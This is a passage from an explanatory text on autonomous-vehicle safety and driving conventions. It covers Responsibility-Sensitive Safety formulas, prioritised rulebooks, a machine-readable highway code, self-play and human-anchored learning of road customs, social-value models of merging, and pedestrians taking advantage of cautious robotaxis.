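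RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions. The direction that became unsafe last determines the response. If a driver swerves into a short gap just ahead of the AV, the two cars were already too close lengthwise, so the swerving driver must stop moving sideways. If she doesn't, the AV must brake or steer away when it can do so without causing another crash.

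At junctions, vehicles on the priority route may drive normally as long as others can stop before entering it. A green light gives priority, but an AV with enough room must still brake for a car stuck in the junction. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street. On one set of assumed values, a pedestrian standing there could move about 50 centimetres before stopping, so the AV must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. If the pedestrian is waiting on the pavement at a red pedestrian light, the AV can pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the AV is too close to stop, RSS does not hold the AV responsible.

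### What the guarantee covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users followed RSS, no collisions would occur. For a single AV among human drivers, the guarantee is weaker. The AV will never be responsible for a crash, where being responsible means having failed to make the proper response. This guarantee is partly true by definition, because the same rules define both how the AV should drive and who is to blame.

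One of their own examples shows that an AV can avoid blame without avoiding harm. An AV follows a car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The AV may be unable to stop or swerve in time. It did nothing wrong, because RSS allowed it to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The swerving driver was not involved in the crash either, so nobody is clearly responsible. If the AV always had to allow for a hidden stationary car, it would need a gap of about 45 metres at 30 metres per second, even with very strong brakes, and they point out that motorway drivers often keep much less.

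The mathematics has stood up fairly well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions lengthwise. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, had found a gap in the formula, which compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. If the car behind has much better brakes, it could hit the leader while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. They added a term for such cases. (It makes no difference in the worked example, where the AV is the one with weaker braking.)

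The proof also assumes that the AV has correctly located and identified every object around it. In the Tempe crash, the software kept reclassifying the woman, and a correct formula doesn't help if it is applied to a misidentified object. Mobileye's proposal handles sensing errors separately, mainly by having independent systems detect each object.

### Choosing the numbers

The difference between 56.5 and 36.3 metres came entirely from one assumption about the AV's brakes. Whether that assumption is cautious depends on the road. Friction limits how hard a car can brake, and *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) gives typical friction values for four kinds of surface. The table applies these values to the AV in the worked example and assumes the leader can still brake at 8 m/s². The last column assumes every car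 is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Surface under the AV | Hardest braking | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 7.8 m/s² | 27 m | 2,250 |
| Wet asphalt | 6.3 m/s² | 34 m | 1,830 |
| Snow or wet leaves | 4.0 m/s² | 57 m | 1,170 |
| Ice or standing water | 1.4 m/s² | about 170 m | about 410 |

An AV that counts on being able to brake at 6 m/s² is therefore relying on not meeting wet leaves. If leaves limit its braking to 4 m/s², then in the worst case that RSS considers, it would hit the car in front at about 12.7 metres per second (28 mph), and the people in that car never agreed to the risk. But if the AV always assumes 4 m/s², each lane carries about a third fewer cars, and everyone behind is delayed. An engineer can measure how often leaves make a road slippery, but can't determine from that alone how much delay is worth accepting to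 protect the people in front.

The assumption about how hard the leader can brake raises the same question. If the AV assumes the leader could stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap grows to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, perhaps with different ones for wet or icy roads and for human drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and calls the line between them social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

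A regulation can set an official value, but that value may still be wrong for a particular car. Koopman and colleagues point out that the values can be wrong if brakes are worn or overheated, if the car in front has sportier tyres, or if it brakes on a cleared strip of road while the car behind is on ice. In their calculations for cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the safe gap ranges from about 40 metres when both cars brake well to 727 metres when the follower is on ice and the leader has excellent grip. The larger gap would be unacceptably long on a dry summer's day.

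Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry road or hills with patches of ice, and prove the car safe within each one. The software then estimates which set it is in and switches as the evidence changes. They concede that uncertainty remains about whether it has chosen correctly. Still, this is an improvement on hiding the uncertainty inside a single braking figure, because engineers can test how often the software chooses wrongly. (Intel funded the work and employed one of the three, so this is criticism from people who wanted RSS to succeed.)

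### Hidden children and blocked traffic

An AV that assumed a child was about to run out from behind every parked car would hardly move, and if all drivers did the same, Koopman and colleagues write, "we'd have gridlock 24 hours a day." RSS allows the AV to assume that hidden road users are there but are not moving unreasonably fast. Whoever sets the maximum speed assumed for a hidden pedestrian decides which children the AV must be ready for, because the model treats a child running out faster than that as an unreasonable situation.

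Koopman and colleagues would adjust an AV's caution to the evidence that a child might run into the road. This is unlikely in the middle of the night and more likely when children are playing nearby, and a ball rolling into the road should make the AV slow right down. They also suggest early AVs could keep below 20 km/h in many conditions. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², a car stops in about 5 metres from 20 km/h and about 23 metres from 50 km/h.

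Too much caution can also endanger people outside the car, since an AV that blocks the road encourages risky overtaking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that careful driving can include making others slow down. RSS therefore lets an AV change lanes if the driver behind has time to react and brake normally. If the AV had to wait for a gap so large that nobody behind needed to slow down, it could never change lanes in busy traffic. The effect in practice again depends on the values chosen for reaction time and braking, because they determine how much braking counts as a "reasonable" burden to place on someone else.

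### Ranking the rules

Sometimes an AV can't follow every rule. Suppose a van has stopped in the AV's lane beside a solid centre line, and the only way past is over the line. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) describes planners that represent traffic rules as obstacles, so that a ban on changing lanes works much like a wall. An AV that treated the centre line this way would wait until the van moved.

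A cost function could let it cross by giving the line a small weight. But when everything has a weight, enough delay can outweigh anything, including danger to an oncoming cyclist. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, offered an alternative that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, each of which measures how badly an outcome violates it. In the simplest case, the planner compares its options on the top rule and uses lower rules only to choose among those that tie. An invented rulebook for the stopped van might give these results:

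| Rule, highest priority first | Stay behind the van | Pull out at once | Wait for a gap, then pull out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance (metres short) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Don't stay blocked for more than 30 seconds (seconds over) | 570 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't cross a solid line (metres driven over it) | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Avoid delay (seconds) | 600 | 3 | 15 |

Pulling out at once would break the safe-distance rule because a car is coming the other way. Of the remaining options, staying put would break the rule about being blocked, so the AV waits for a gap and then crosses the line. No amount of time saved could justify any reduction in safe distance.

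This result depends on someone having thought to include the rule about being blocked. Without that rule, the AV would wait behind the van for ten minutes to avoid touching the solid line. If the designers fixed this by ranking avoiding delay above obeying the solid line, the AV would cross solid lines whenever doing so saved a second, for example to overtake a slow tractor.

Under a strict ranking, even a tiny difference on the first rule also overrides any difference on the rules below it. If the first rule measured the probability of a collision, which is never quite zero, staying behind the van would probably win every time by a tiny margin. The designers would have to decide how small a risk to treat as zero, and that threshold would set the trade-off between safety and time. A ranking is still easier to argue about in public than a list of weights, because people can have a view on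 whether clearing a blocked road matters more than a painted line, but few could say whether the line deserves a weight of 3 or 30.

Designers of a rulebook can leave two rules tied or unranked. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it. That matters to a company that wants to add a city's local rules without disturbing its safety rules.

### A digital highway code

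A company that writes its own formulas is also interpreting the law, largely out of public view. In 2019, researchers and a company that develops self-driving cars jointly called for a complete, public set of machine-readable traffic laws and conventions, which they named a Digital Highway Code. According to Tennant and colleagues, it would specify when a vehicle may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, mount the pavement or pass a broken traffic light.

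*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) sets out a way to build a digital highway code. It separates what a rule requires in space from what it requires in time, draws the sequence of steps as a diagram, and adds clocks. The result is a timed automaton, a model that moves between states according to events and elapsed time. Running two of these models together can reveal conflicts, such as a junction where a vehicle couldn't obey both rules. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), McLachlan, Neil and colleagues addressed an earlier step by developing a way to break legal language into requirements that programmers and the public can follow.

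Tennant and colleagues predict that when road rules are written into code, the distinctions between law, advice and custom will be lost, rules that now leave room for judgement will become rigid, and rules that vary from place to place will become uniform.

There is a strong case that road rules harden when they are written into software. Britain's Highway Code expects drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the weather and the people around them, and many country roads have no sign giving a limit. Software can adapt only through quantities that someone has defined, such as the 3-second exception and the 56.5-metre gap. Rulebooks add a little flexibility by letting one rule override another, but only in an order fixed beforehand. Hardening can also have benefits. Tennant and colleagues point out that a digital code could, for the first time, enforce exact minimum distances for following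 and passing, which a cyclist might prefer to a driver's judgement.

Whether driving software preserves the distinction between law and courtesy depends on its design. Maierhofer and colleagues turned statutes, a treaty and court judgments into the same kind of formula, which doesn't record whether breaking a rule is a crime or merely bad manners. The language-model system that separates requirements from advice keeps part of the distinction, and a rulebook can rank law above courtesy. But a ranking still loses the difference between answering to a court for breaking the law and answering to other drivers for being rude, because the planner treats both kinds of rule as entries on the same list.

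Standardisation looks least certain, at least between countries. Companies can load German rules in Germany and British ones in Britain, and Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks with local culture in mind. Tennant and colleagues reply that RSS leaves only a narrow range of things to tune, although its makers say it can be tuned to local practice. Their argument is stronger for local habits that a code built from written law would leave out. One example is the "Pittsburgh left", in which the first driver turning left at a new green light goes before the oncoming traffic.

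Tennant and colleagues also worry that rules written for AVs will spread to everyone else. One engineer they interviewed asked why the law shouldn't change to follow his company's rules if those rules were good, and an Intel editorial suggested that digitised principles of cautious driving might become an enforceable contract. A human driver who keeps a two-second gap at 20 metres per second is 40 metres behind the car in front. She is driving safely under the standard that assumes braking of 6 m/s², but is more than 16 metres too close under the one that assumes 4 m/s². RSS would allow separate values for human drivers, but somebody would still have to choose them. Tennant and colleagues complain that such choices are being made in the specialised language of technical standards, where most road users will never see them.

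## Learning the conventions human drivers already follow

Nobody has a complete list of local driving habits such as the Pittsburgh left, but driving software could learn these conventions. Imitation learning gets them from recordings of human drivers, which are expensive to collect and contain few dangerous moments. In self-play, an agent learns in simulation by interacting with copies of itself. This needs no human recordings, and one consumer graphics card can now simulate about 60 years of driving in 15 hours. But the copies may converge on conventions that no human driver follows.

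### Competent drivers on the wrong side

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain that self-play training, if it converges, reaches an equilibrium, and that no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game of this kind. A program that has only ever played itself can therefore compete with a human champion.

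Driving has no such guarantee, because it has many equilibria and a strategy from one can fail badly among people who follow another. In the side-of-the-road game, copies that all keep left never meet head-on, so they get the maximum score in training, but one of them would crash almost at once on an American road. The side they learn depends on chance, because training reinforces whichever habit is more common early on.

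More training doesn't help with this. It makes the copies better at driving on the left.

### Lanes and signals without a rulebook

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) studied which road rules emerge among simulated cars when nobody programs any. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for jerky control and slow progress. The reward had no terms for lanes, signals or priority. Every car used the same neural network and sensed its surroundings through a simulated lidar with a range of 50 metres, which the researchers could make noisier by dropping a random share of its beams at each step.

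Several familiar rules appeared. At a simulated crossroads, eight cars kept to two lanes on the right-hand side of the road and took turns according to a traffic signal. At a junction copied from a real map, the car that arrived first left first about 85% of the time. On a one-way highway, fast and slow cars sorted themselves into separate lanes.

These patterns depended heavily on how crowded the road was. A lone car ignored the signal, since there were no other cars to hit. A few cars at the crossroads settled into circling it like a roundabout. They adopted lanes and obeyed the signal consistently only when there was more traffic.

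The conventions also depended on imperfect sensors. A car that sees everything can run a red light when it spots a gap, but a car with a noisy sensor can't be sure the gap is there, so it benefits more from a rule that lets it assume what the others will do. Lanes were most consistent when the researchers dropped 25% or 50% of the sensor beams, although at 75% the cars could no longer learn properly. A simulator with perfect sensors therefore removes much of the reason for road rules.

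The experiment is better evidence that some conventions emerge than that the conventions human drivers follow do. The cars received the signal as a number, and the researchers worked out which number meant red and which meant green from the trained cars' behaviour. The fast cars on the highway used the right-hand lane, whereas drivers in countries that keep right normally overtake on the left. "First come, first served" is also only one possible priority rule, and it is wrong where a side street meets a main road.

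Some of the measurements were also lenient. Pal and colleagues report that 98.45% of their cars kept a safe distance, close to the 99.56% they found in recordings of human drivers. But their formula assumes the car in front holds its speed, so the required gap is the square of the *difference* in speed divided by twice the maximum braking deceleration. When both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the required gap is zero, so a tailgating car would count as keeping a safe distance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety required 56.5 metres at the same speeds in the worked example above.

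### Twenty observations of the local custom

Lerer and Peysakhovich studied the choice of convention directly. They trained ten agents to move around a small grid, where each could see only its immediate surroundings. An agent earned 1 point for each goal it reached, and lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers trained the agents from scratch 20 times. In some runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others they learned to keep right. Agents from the same run did well together, but an agent from a left-hand run scored poorly when placed with nine from a right-hand run.

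Their remedy was to show the agent a little of the group's behaviour while it trained. The agent then maximises a combined score:

score = expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s)

The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s. The sum is over the recorded observations, each of which pairs a situation with what a group member did in it. The weight λ sets how much the recordings count. Suppose there are 20 recordings and λ is 1. A policy that gives each recorded action a probability of 90% loses about 2 points, while one that gives each 10% loses about 46. Keeping left and keeping right earn the same reward, so even a modest penalty can determine which one the agent learns.

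With 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, the newcomer's reward approached that of an agent that had trained with the group from the start. An agent that learned from the same observations by imitation alone drove badly, since 20 examples are too few to teach driving. The newcomer learned to drive through self-play and needed the observations only to identify which of two ways of driving the group used.

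The method could also find a convention that self-play alone missed. In a hunting game, two agents could each gather plants safely or jointly catch a stag, which brought a higher reward but gave nothing to an agent that tried it alone. Ordinary self-play never learned joint hunting, because early in training the partner was too unreliable. With a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted together, the method often learned it. Some courtesies on the road may work the same way, since a driver who relies on being let in does well only where others let people in.

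The figure of 20 doesn't carry over to real streets, however. The grid had two possible conventions, while a town has many customs, most of which apply only in particular places. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their method on a group of other trained agents. They also assume that the group already follows a stable convention, but human drivers on the same street may disagree about what a flash of the headlights means.

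### A billion kilometres, and a list of rewards

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied the idea at a very large scale with a simulator called Gigaflow. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated town has up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by a single network.

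Each agent is rewarded for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying centred in its lane and facing the right direction. It is penalised for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating harshly. The simulator randomly varies the weights of these terms between agents, and each agent has access only to its own. Most agents drive sensibly, some are likely to run a light, and a very few will drive against the traffic, so the network has to learn to cope with drivers whose behaviour it can't reliably predict.

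The resulting driver beat the best specialised systems on three standard benchmarks without having seen any human driving. On one of them it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and its own fault. In a long simulation with every agent set to put safety first, it averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. They mention that Americans average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison favours the software, which was driving in simulation among careful copies of itself that shared its conventions. They accept that nobody can make claims about physical roads until someone transfers such a policy to a real car.

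The Gigaflow paper describes its reward as "minimalistic", while a later team with one author in common counts nine individually tuned terms. Both descriptions are defensible, but it matters more here that the reward encourages agents to follow lanes and stop at red lights. Gigaflow is strong evidence that self-play can teach skill, but rather weak evidence that it finds human conventions unaided, because its engineers wrote several of the most important ones into the reward.

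In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia set out to build something like Gigaflow on a detailed map of their own city, where they hope to use it in a real car. Their reward had no term for giving way. They then staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed. None of the meetings ended in a crash, but the car on the main road, which had the right of way, gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the yield line from both cars, the outcome changed in just one case.

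The simulated cars solved the junction game described earlier but ignored the sign that shows who should wait. A human driver on a main road doesn't expect to stop, and one who did might be hit from behind.

Pedestrians got equally mixed treatment. The software stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped short in 14% of cases, drove over the crossing behind the person in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. The reward did penalise red lights, but only for driving over the stop line in the car's own lane. Of 110 red-light violations the team inspected, about 16% involved the car swinging into the oncoming lane to go round the end of the line. (Most of the others came from a difference between the simulators over what counts as running a light.)

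The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, and the one in these tests had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. That may well account for some of its collisions. Scale alone seems less likely to fix the yielding, because nothing in the reward makes it better for a car on the side road to wait. An explicit reward for yielding could, but Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way for software to tell whether a car has yielded at a line. People do this without a formula, which is a good reason to go back to recordings of human driving.

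### Holding self-play close to human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, kept the reward as bare as possible: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. An agent with such a reward might learn to drive in reverse, as they point out. To prevent that, they first trained a small network to imitate a sample of recorded driving. They froze this network, which they call the anchor, and then trained a new driver from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for straying from what the anchor would do. Training minimises:

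L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E_o [ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ]

The first term comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and falls as the driver earns more reward. In the second, o is what the driver observes, τ is the anchor, π_θ is the driver in training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. E_o means the average over the situations the driver actually gets into. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

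D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ_a τ(a | o) · log [ τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ]

At a junction where the anchor gives way 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time, a driver with the same probabilities incurs no penalty. The penalty is about 0.83 for a driver that gives way only 20% of the time, and about 3.2 for one that gives way only 1% of the time. It is therefore largest for a driver that almost never does what people usually do. The penalty doesn't forbid departures from the anchor, so a driver will still tend to depart from it when that avoids a crash.

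An earlier system, *SPACeR* (2025), also anchored self-play to a model of human driving, but that model was large and trained on hundreds of thousands of recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to know how little human driving data would be enough. They tested each software driver in 10,000 short scenes from a dataset published by Waymo, none of which it had seen in training. The software drove one car, and everything else moved exactly as it had in the recording.

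| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

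Anchoring drivers to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation system trained on 52 days of human driving. The collisions were also milder. Among the unanchored drivers' at-fault collisions, 23.3% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 2.0% among the anchored drivers'. However, the anchored drivers left the road about twice as often.

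The anchored driver was also slower, finishing a scene in 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 for the unanchored one. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so an agent rewarded for arriving has an incentive to arrive as soon as it can, whereas most people are content to arrive on time. In the videos, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the anchored driver leave longer gaps and yield more at junctions.

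### What replayed traffic can't test

The recorded road users in these tests do not react to the car controlled by the software. If that car pulls out in front of a recorded car, the recorded car continues on its original path and hits it. Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately because a recorded car may run into a stationary one from behind.

A low collision rate in such a test shows that the software can fit in with what people did around a different car. It doesn't show whether people would have understood the software's intentions, let it in or taken advantage of it, because the recorded drivers can't react to it. Pushy driving does badly in the test because nobody brakes to let the car through, while timid driving may score better than it should because nobody behind the car loses patience.

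A comparison in the same paper shows how easily the score can mislead. Some agents trained directly against the recordings, without self-play, had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, a lower rate than any driver in the table. They had become very good at avoiding recorded cars, which never respond, but their collision rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when every car in the scene ran the same software and so reacted.

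The slower pace also makes the main result harder to interpret. The anchored driver may have learned when people expect to go first, or it may have learned to hang back, which would reduce collisions under almost any convention. Both probably contributed, and the collision rates alone can't separate them. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored drivers' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although they still beat the alternatives. Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains unclear how far these results carry over to real roads. A better test would put people in the other cars, at least in a driving simulator.

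### Moving to a new city

A driving network trained on recordings from one city still follows that city's conventions in another. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a network to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it on simulated streets in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal 42% of the time. A network trained in Singapore and tested in Boston kept left and hit an oncoming car within four seconds.

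AV companies usually adapt to a new city by recording more driving there. Wang and colleagues used only a lane map of Singapore and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density. They trained the Boston-trained model further by self-play on this map, with a penalty like Cornelisse's for straying from its original driving behaviour. Its success rate rose to over 90%. It also moved more like Singapore's human drivers, with its score on a standard measure of realism rising from 0.68 to about 0.77. A network trained to imitate 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore reached only 55% and 0.70.

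The Boston driver improved much more in Singapore when it did its self-play there than when it did it in Boston. It probably had to learn mostly the shape of the streets, since the original driver left the road in 36% of its Singapore scenes, and after local practice it did so in about 1%.

It also got the side of the road from the map, because a lane map records which way traffic runs. The same is true of *TerraZero*, a system from the company Applied Intuition that trains without human demonstrations. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report that left-hand driving emerged "without explicit supervision", but their simulator penalises travel against the direction of the lane. On a map whose left-hand lanes run forwards, that penalty is enough to produce left-hand driving. The result is still useful because it means one driver can serve both countries that drive on the left and those that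 drive on the right.

Wang and colleagues list local driving culture, which includes customs that no map records, among the things their method struggles to capture. Their penalty may even make local customs harder to learn, because it keeps the software close to Boston drivers' habits. In the main tests, their software controlled every moving vehicle, so a Boston custom that would confuse Singaporean drivers would not have caused any failures, though it might have lowered the realism score.

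All of these systems also receive a list of nearby objects, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) narrows that gap by training a teacher network on such lists, then training a second network to imitate it using only images.

### What imitation copies

Recordings show what drivers do, which isn't always what they should do or even what they think they should do. A camera on the roof of a car records behaviour but not the criticism that sustains a social norm.

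Speeding is the obvious example. Imagine a street where 70% of recorded drivers exceed the limit. The penalty above would be about 2.6 for a driver that speeds there 1% of the time, because obeying the law departs from human driving, and zero for one that speeds as often as everyone else. An imitator could also learn worse habits, such as the racial bias in yielding to pedestrians mentioned earlier, if its sensors detected the relevant cues.

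Self-play can correct faults in the recordings, but only those the reward punishes. Cornelisse's drivers crashed far less than the anchor policies they were trained to stay close to, because the reward punished crashes. That reward has no term for speed limits, and if anything it encourages driving fast. An engineer who wants a driver that keeps to the limit has to add a term for it, and another for yielding to waiting pedestrians, which brings back some of the hand-tuning that the human data was supposed to replace.

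Cornelisse and colleagues took their demonstrations only from the vehicle that carried the sensors, reasoning that its trajectory is typically the best in each scene. This probably excluded the worst driving, but it also means that the "human" conventions in their anchor come from a company's test vehicle, which may be driven more cautiously than the cars around it.

Half an hour of driving is only 200 nine-second clips. That seems to be enough to learn that people leave a gap between cars and don't drive sideways. It is unlikely to include a Pittsburgh left and may include hardly any cyclists, who are rare even in Waymo's full dataset, according to Wu and colleagues. A team that wants its software to treat cyclists well would need to decide what good examples look like and then record them.

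## Giving way, merging and being taken advantage of

The recorded traffic in the replay tests described above did not react to the software, but merging into busy traffic usually depends on other drivers reacting. A driver on the main road has to slow down, even though she has the right of way. Tennant and colleagues class letting another driver in as one of the road's implicit rules, which the law leaves to drivers. An AV joining a busy road therefore has to predict how drivers on that road will behave and how its own movements will change their behaviour.

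### A merge, step by step

Suppose an AV on a slip road is level with a 15-metre gap between two cars and travelling at their speed, but needs 25 metres to merge. If its planner forecasts that the driver behind the gap will hold her speed, the gap stays at 15 metres in every forecast and every path into the lane scores badly. The AV then carries on to the end of the slip road and stops, which makes merging even harder.

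Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the planner a model of how the other driver would respond to each thing the AV might do:

AV's plan = the u_A that maximises R_A(u_A, u_H*(u_A))

driver's response: u_H*(u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_A, u_H)

Here u_A and u_H are the actions of the AV and the human driver, and R_A and R_H are their rewards. The researchers estimated R_H by inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring the rewards that would explain recorded driving.

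On the slip road, this planner would compare two forecasts. If the AV stays in the middle of its lane, the driver's best response is to hold her speed. If the AV indicates and drifts towards the line, her best response is to slow by 2 metres per second, because a close pass would bother her more than a short delay. After 5 seconds, the gap would have grown by 10 metres and the AV could move in. The planner keeps checking its forecast against what she does. If the gap hasn't started to grow after a second or two, the AV can try to merge behind her instead.

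In simulation, the planner influenced people in ways that nobody had programmed. It pulled in front of a human driver to slow her down, and at a four-way crossing it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. The method is the same in both cases, and only the AV's reward determines whether it pressures other drivers or helps them.

An AV can also act to find out what a driver wants. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated AV brakes in front of a car to see whether its driver would like to go faster. If the AV held its speed, it would mistake a driver stuck behind it for one who was content with that speed. If she appears to want to go faster than a set speed (23 metres per second in the example), the AV blocks her beside the widest gap in the next lane so that she moves over. She may well end up better off, but she never agreed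 to the test, and a real driver might respond to a car that brakes for no visible reason by tailgating it.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that planners of this kind were making cars more aggressive. A planner that predicts people will brake to avoid a crash can treat the road in front of them as free space, unless its cost function includes the inconvenience to them. The paper proposes adding a courtesy term, and reports that the term also helps explain how people drove in a set of motorway recordings.

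Sadigh's formula also assumes that the AV moves first and the human adapts. If the driver on the main road likewise expects the AV to adapt, neither slows down.

### How much another driver's time counts

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, dropped the assumption that one side leads. Their planner adjusts each driver's plan to the other's until the two reach an equilibrium. They also dropped the assumption that everyone is selfish, using a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much weight someone gives to another person's reward by an angle, φ (phi):

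utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other's reward

At 0° only her own reward counts, and at 45° both count equally. Suppose letting a car in costs a driver 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5. If refusing scores zero, she lets the car in when:

−2 cos(φ) + 5 sin(φ) > 0, so tan(φ) > 2/5, so φ > about 22°

| Orientation | Angle φ | Utility of letting the car in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
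| Altruistic | 90° | 5.00 | Lets it in |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2.12 | Lets it in |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2.00 | Refuses |
| Competitive | −45° | −4.95 | Refuses |

If she lost 6 seconds by letting the car in, the threshold would rise to about 50°, and even a prosocial driver would refuse because the two drivers together would lose time. The two-car formula leaves out the drivers behind her. If she and four drivers behind her each lose 2 seconds, they lose 10 seconds in total to save the merging driver 5.

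An AV has to infer a driver's angle from how she drives. It predicts the path she would take at each of several angles, compares the predictions with what she does, and favours the angles whose predictions fit best. A driver who drops back probably has a high angle, and the AV can plan to go in front of her.

Schwarting and colleagues tested these predictions on 92 recorded merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Setting its error at 1, they measured the squared error in predicted position for three versions of the model:

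| Prediction method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 |
| Interaction, all drivers egoistic | 0.947 |
| Interaction, one best-fitting angle per driver | 0.821 |
| Interaction, angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The headline improvement of 25% compares the full model with a method that ignores interaction. Compared with a model that assumes drivers interact but are selfish, the improvement is about 20%. The 25% is also a reduction in squared error, so the typical error in metres fell by only about 13%, which is still useful when a car has to choose between gaps.

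The angle may not measure a driver's character. In one recorded merge, the driver on the main road looked egoistic at 2 seconds, when she left too small a gap, more prosocial at 5 seconds, when she dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car was in. Her character is unlikely to have changed twice in one merge, so the angle seems to describe what a driver is doing at each moment. That is enough for prediction, but it is weak evidence that she is selfish. Similarly, merging drivers were found to be more competitive than others, but they may push because their lane is about to end.

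The team tested the planner itself only in simulation. In one test, an AV waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic let two egoistic cars pass, then turned when an altruistic driver slowed down. The software had to work out who would yield, but the simulated drivers behaved according to the model it was using, and real drivers may not.

Designers also have to choose an angle for the AV. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable, that the user could choose the angle, or that it could change with the situation and become more competitive during a merge. If riders choose the angle, they decide how much weight the AV gives to other road users' time.

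### The car that always yields

Once people learn that a car will always give way, they have less reason to give way to it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this as a game of chicken at a crosswalk. Pedestrians hesitate to cross in front of human drivers partly because a driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. An AV designed to avoid any collision removes most of that doubt, so pedestrians can cross in front of it with little fear.

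With the payoffs from the earlier junction game, stepping out is worth 1 − 11p to a pedestrian, where p is now the chance that the car keeps going. If one driver in five would keep going, stepping out is worth −1.2 and she waits. If an AV would keep going only once in a thousand times, stepping out is worth almost 1 and she does it. There is a physical limit, because no software can stop a car in less than its braking distance.

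A stranger gains little from learning that one human driver is generous. But every car in a robotaxi fleet can run the same software, so someone who learns how one car responds to pushy behavior has learned how thousands respond.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on who has priority. Pedestrians who make an AV wait at a crossing may only be using a right that human drivers often ignore. Millard-Ball expected that AVs' caution could help make cities friendlier to pedestrians, but would also slow AVs down in busy districts and make them less attractive to passengers. Some cities might welcome that, given how pedestrians lost the roadway. A driver who cuts in front of an AV because she knows it will brake is harder to defend, since the AV's passengers lose time and anyone following closely may run into it.

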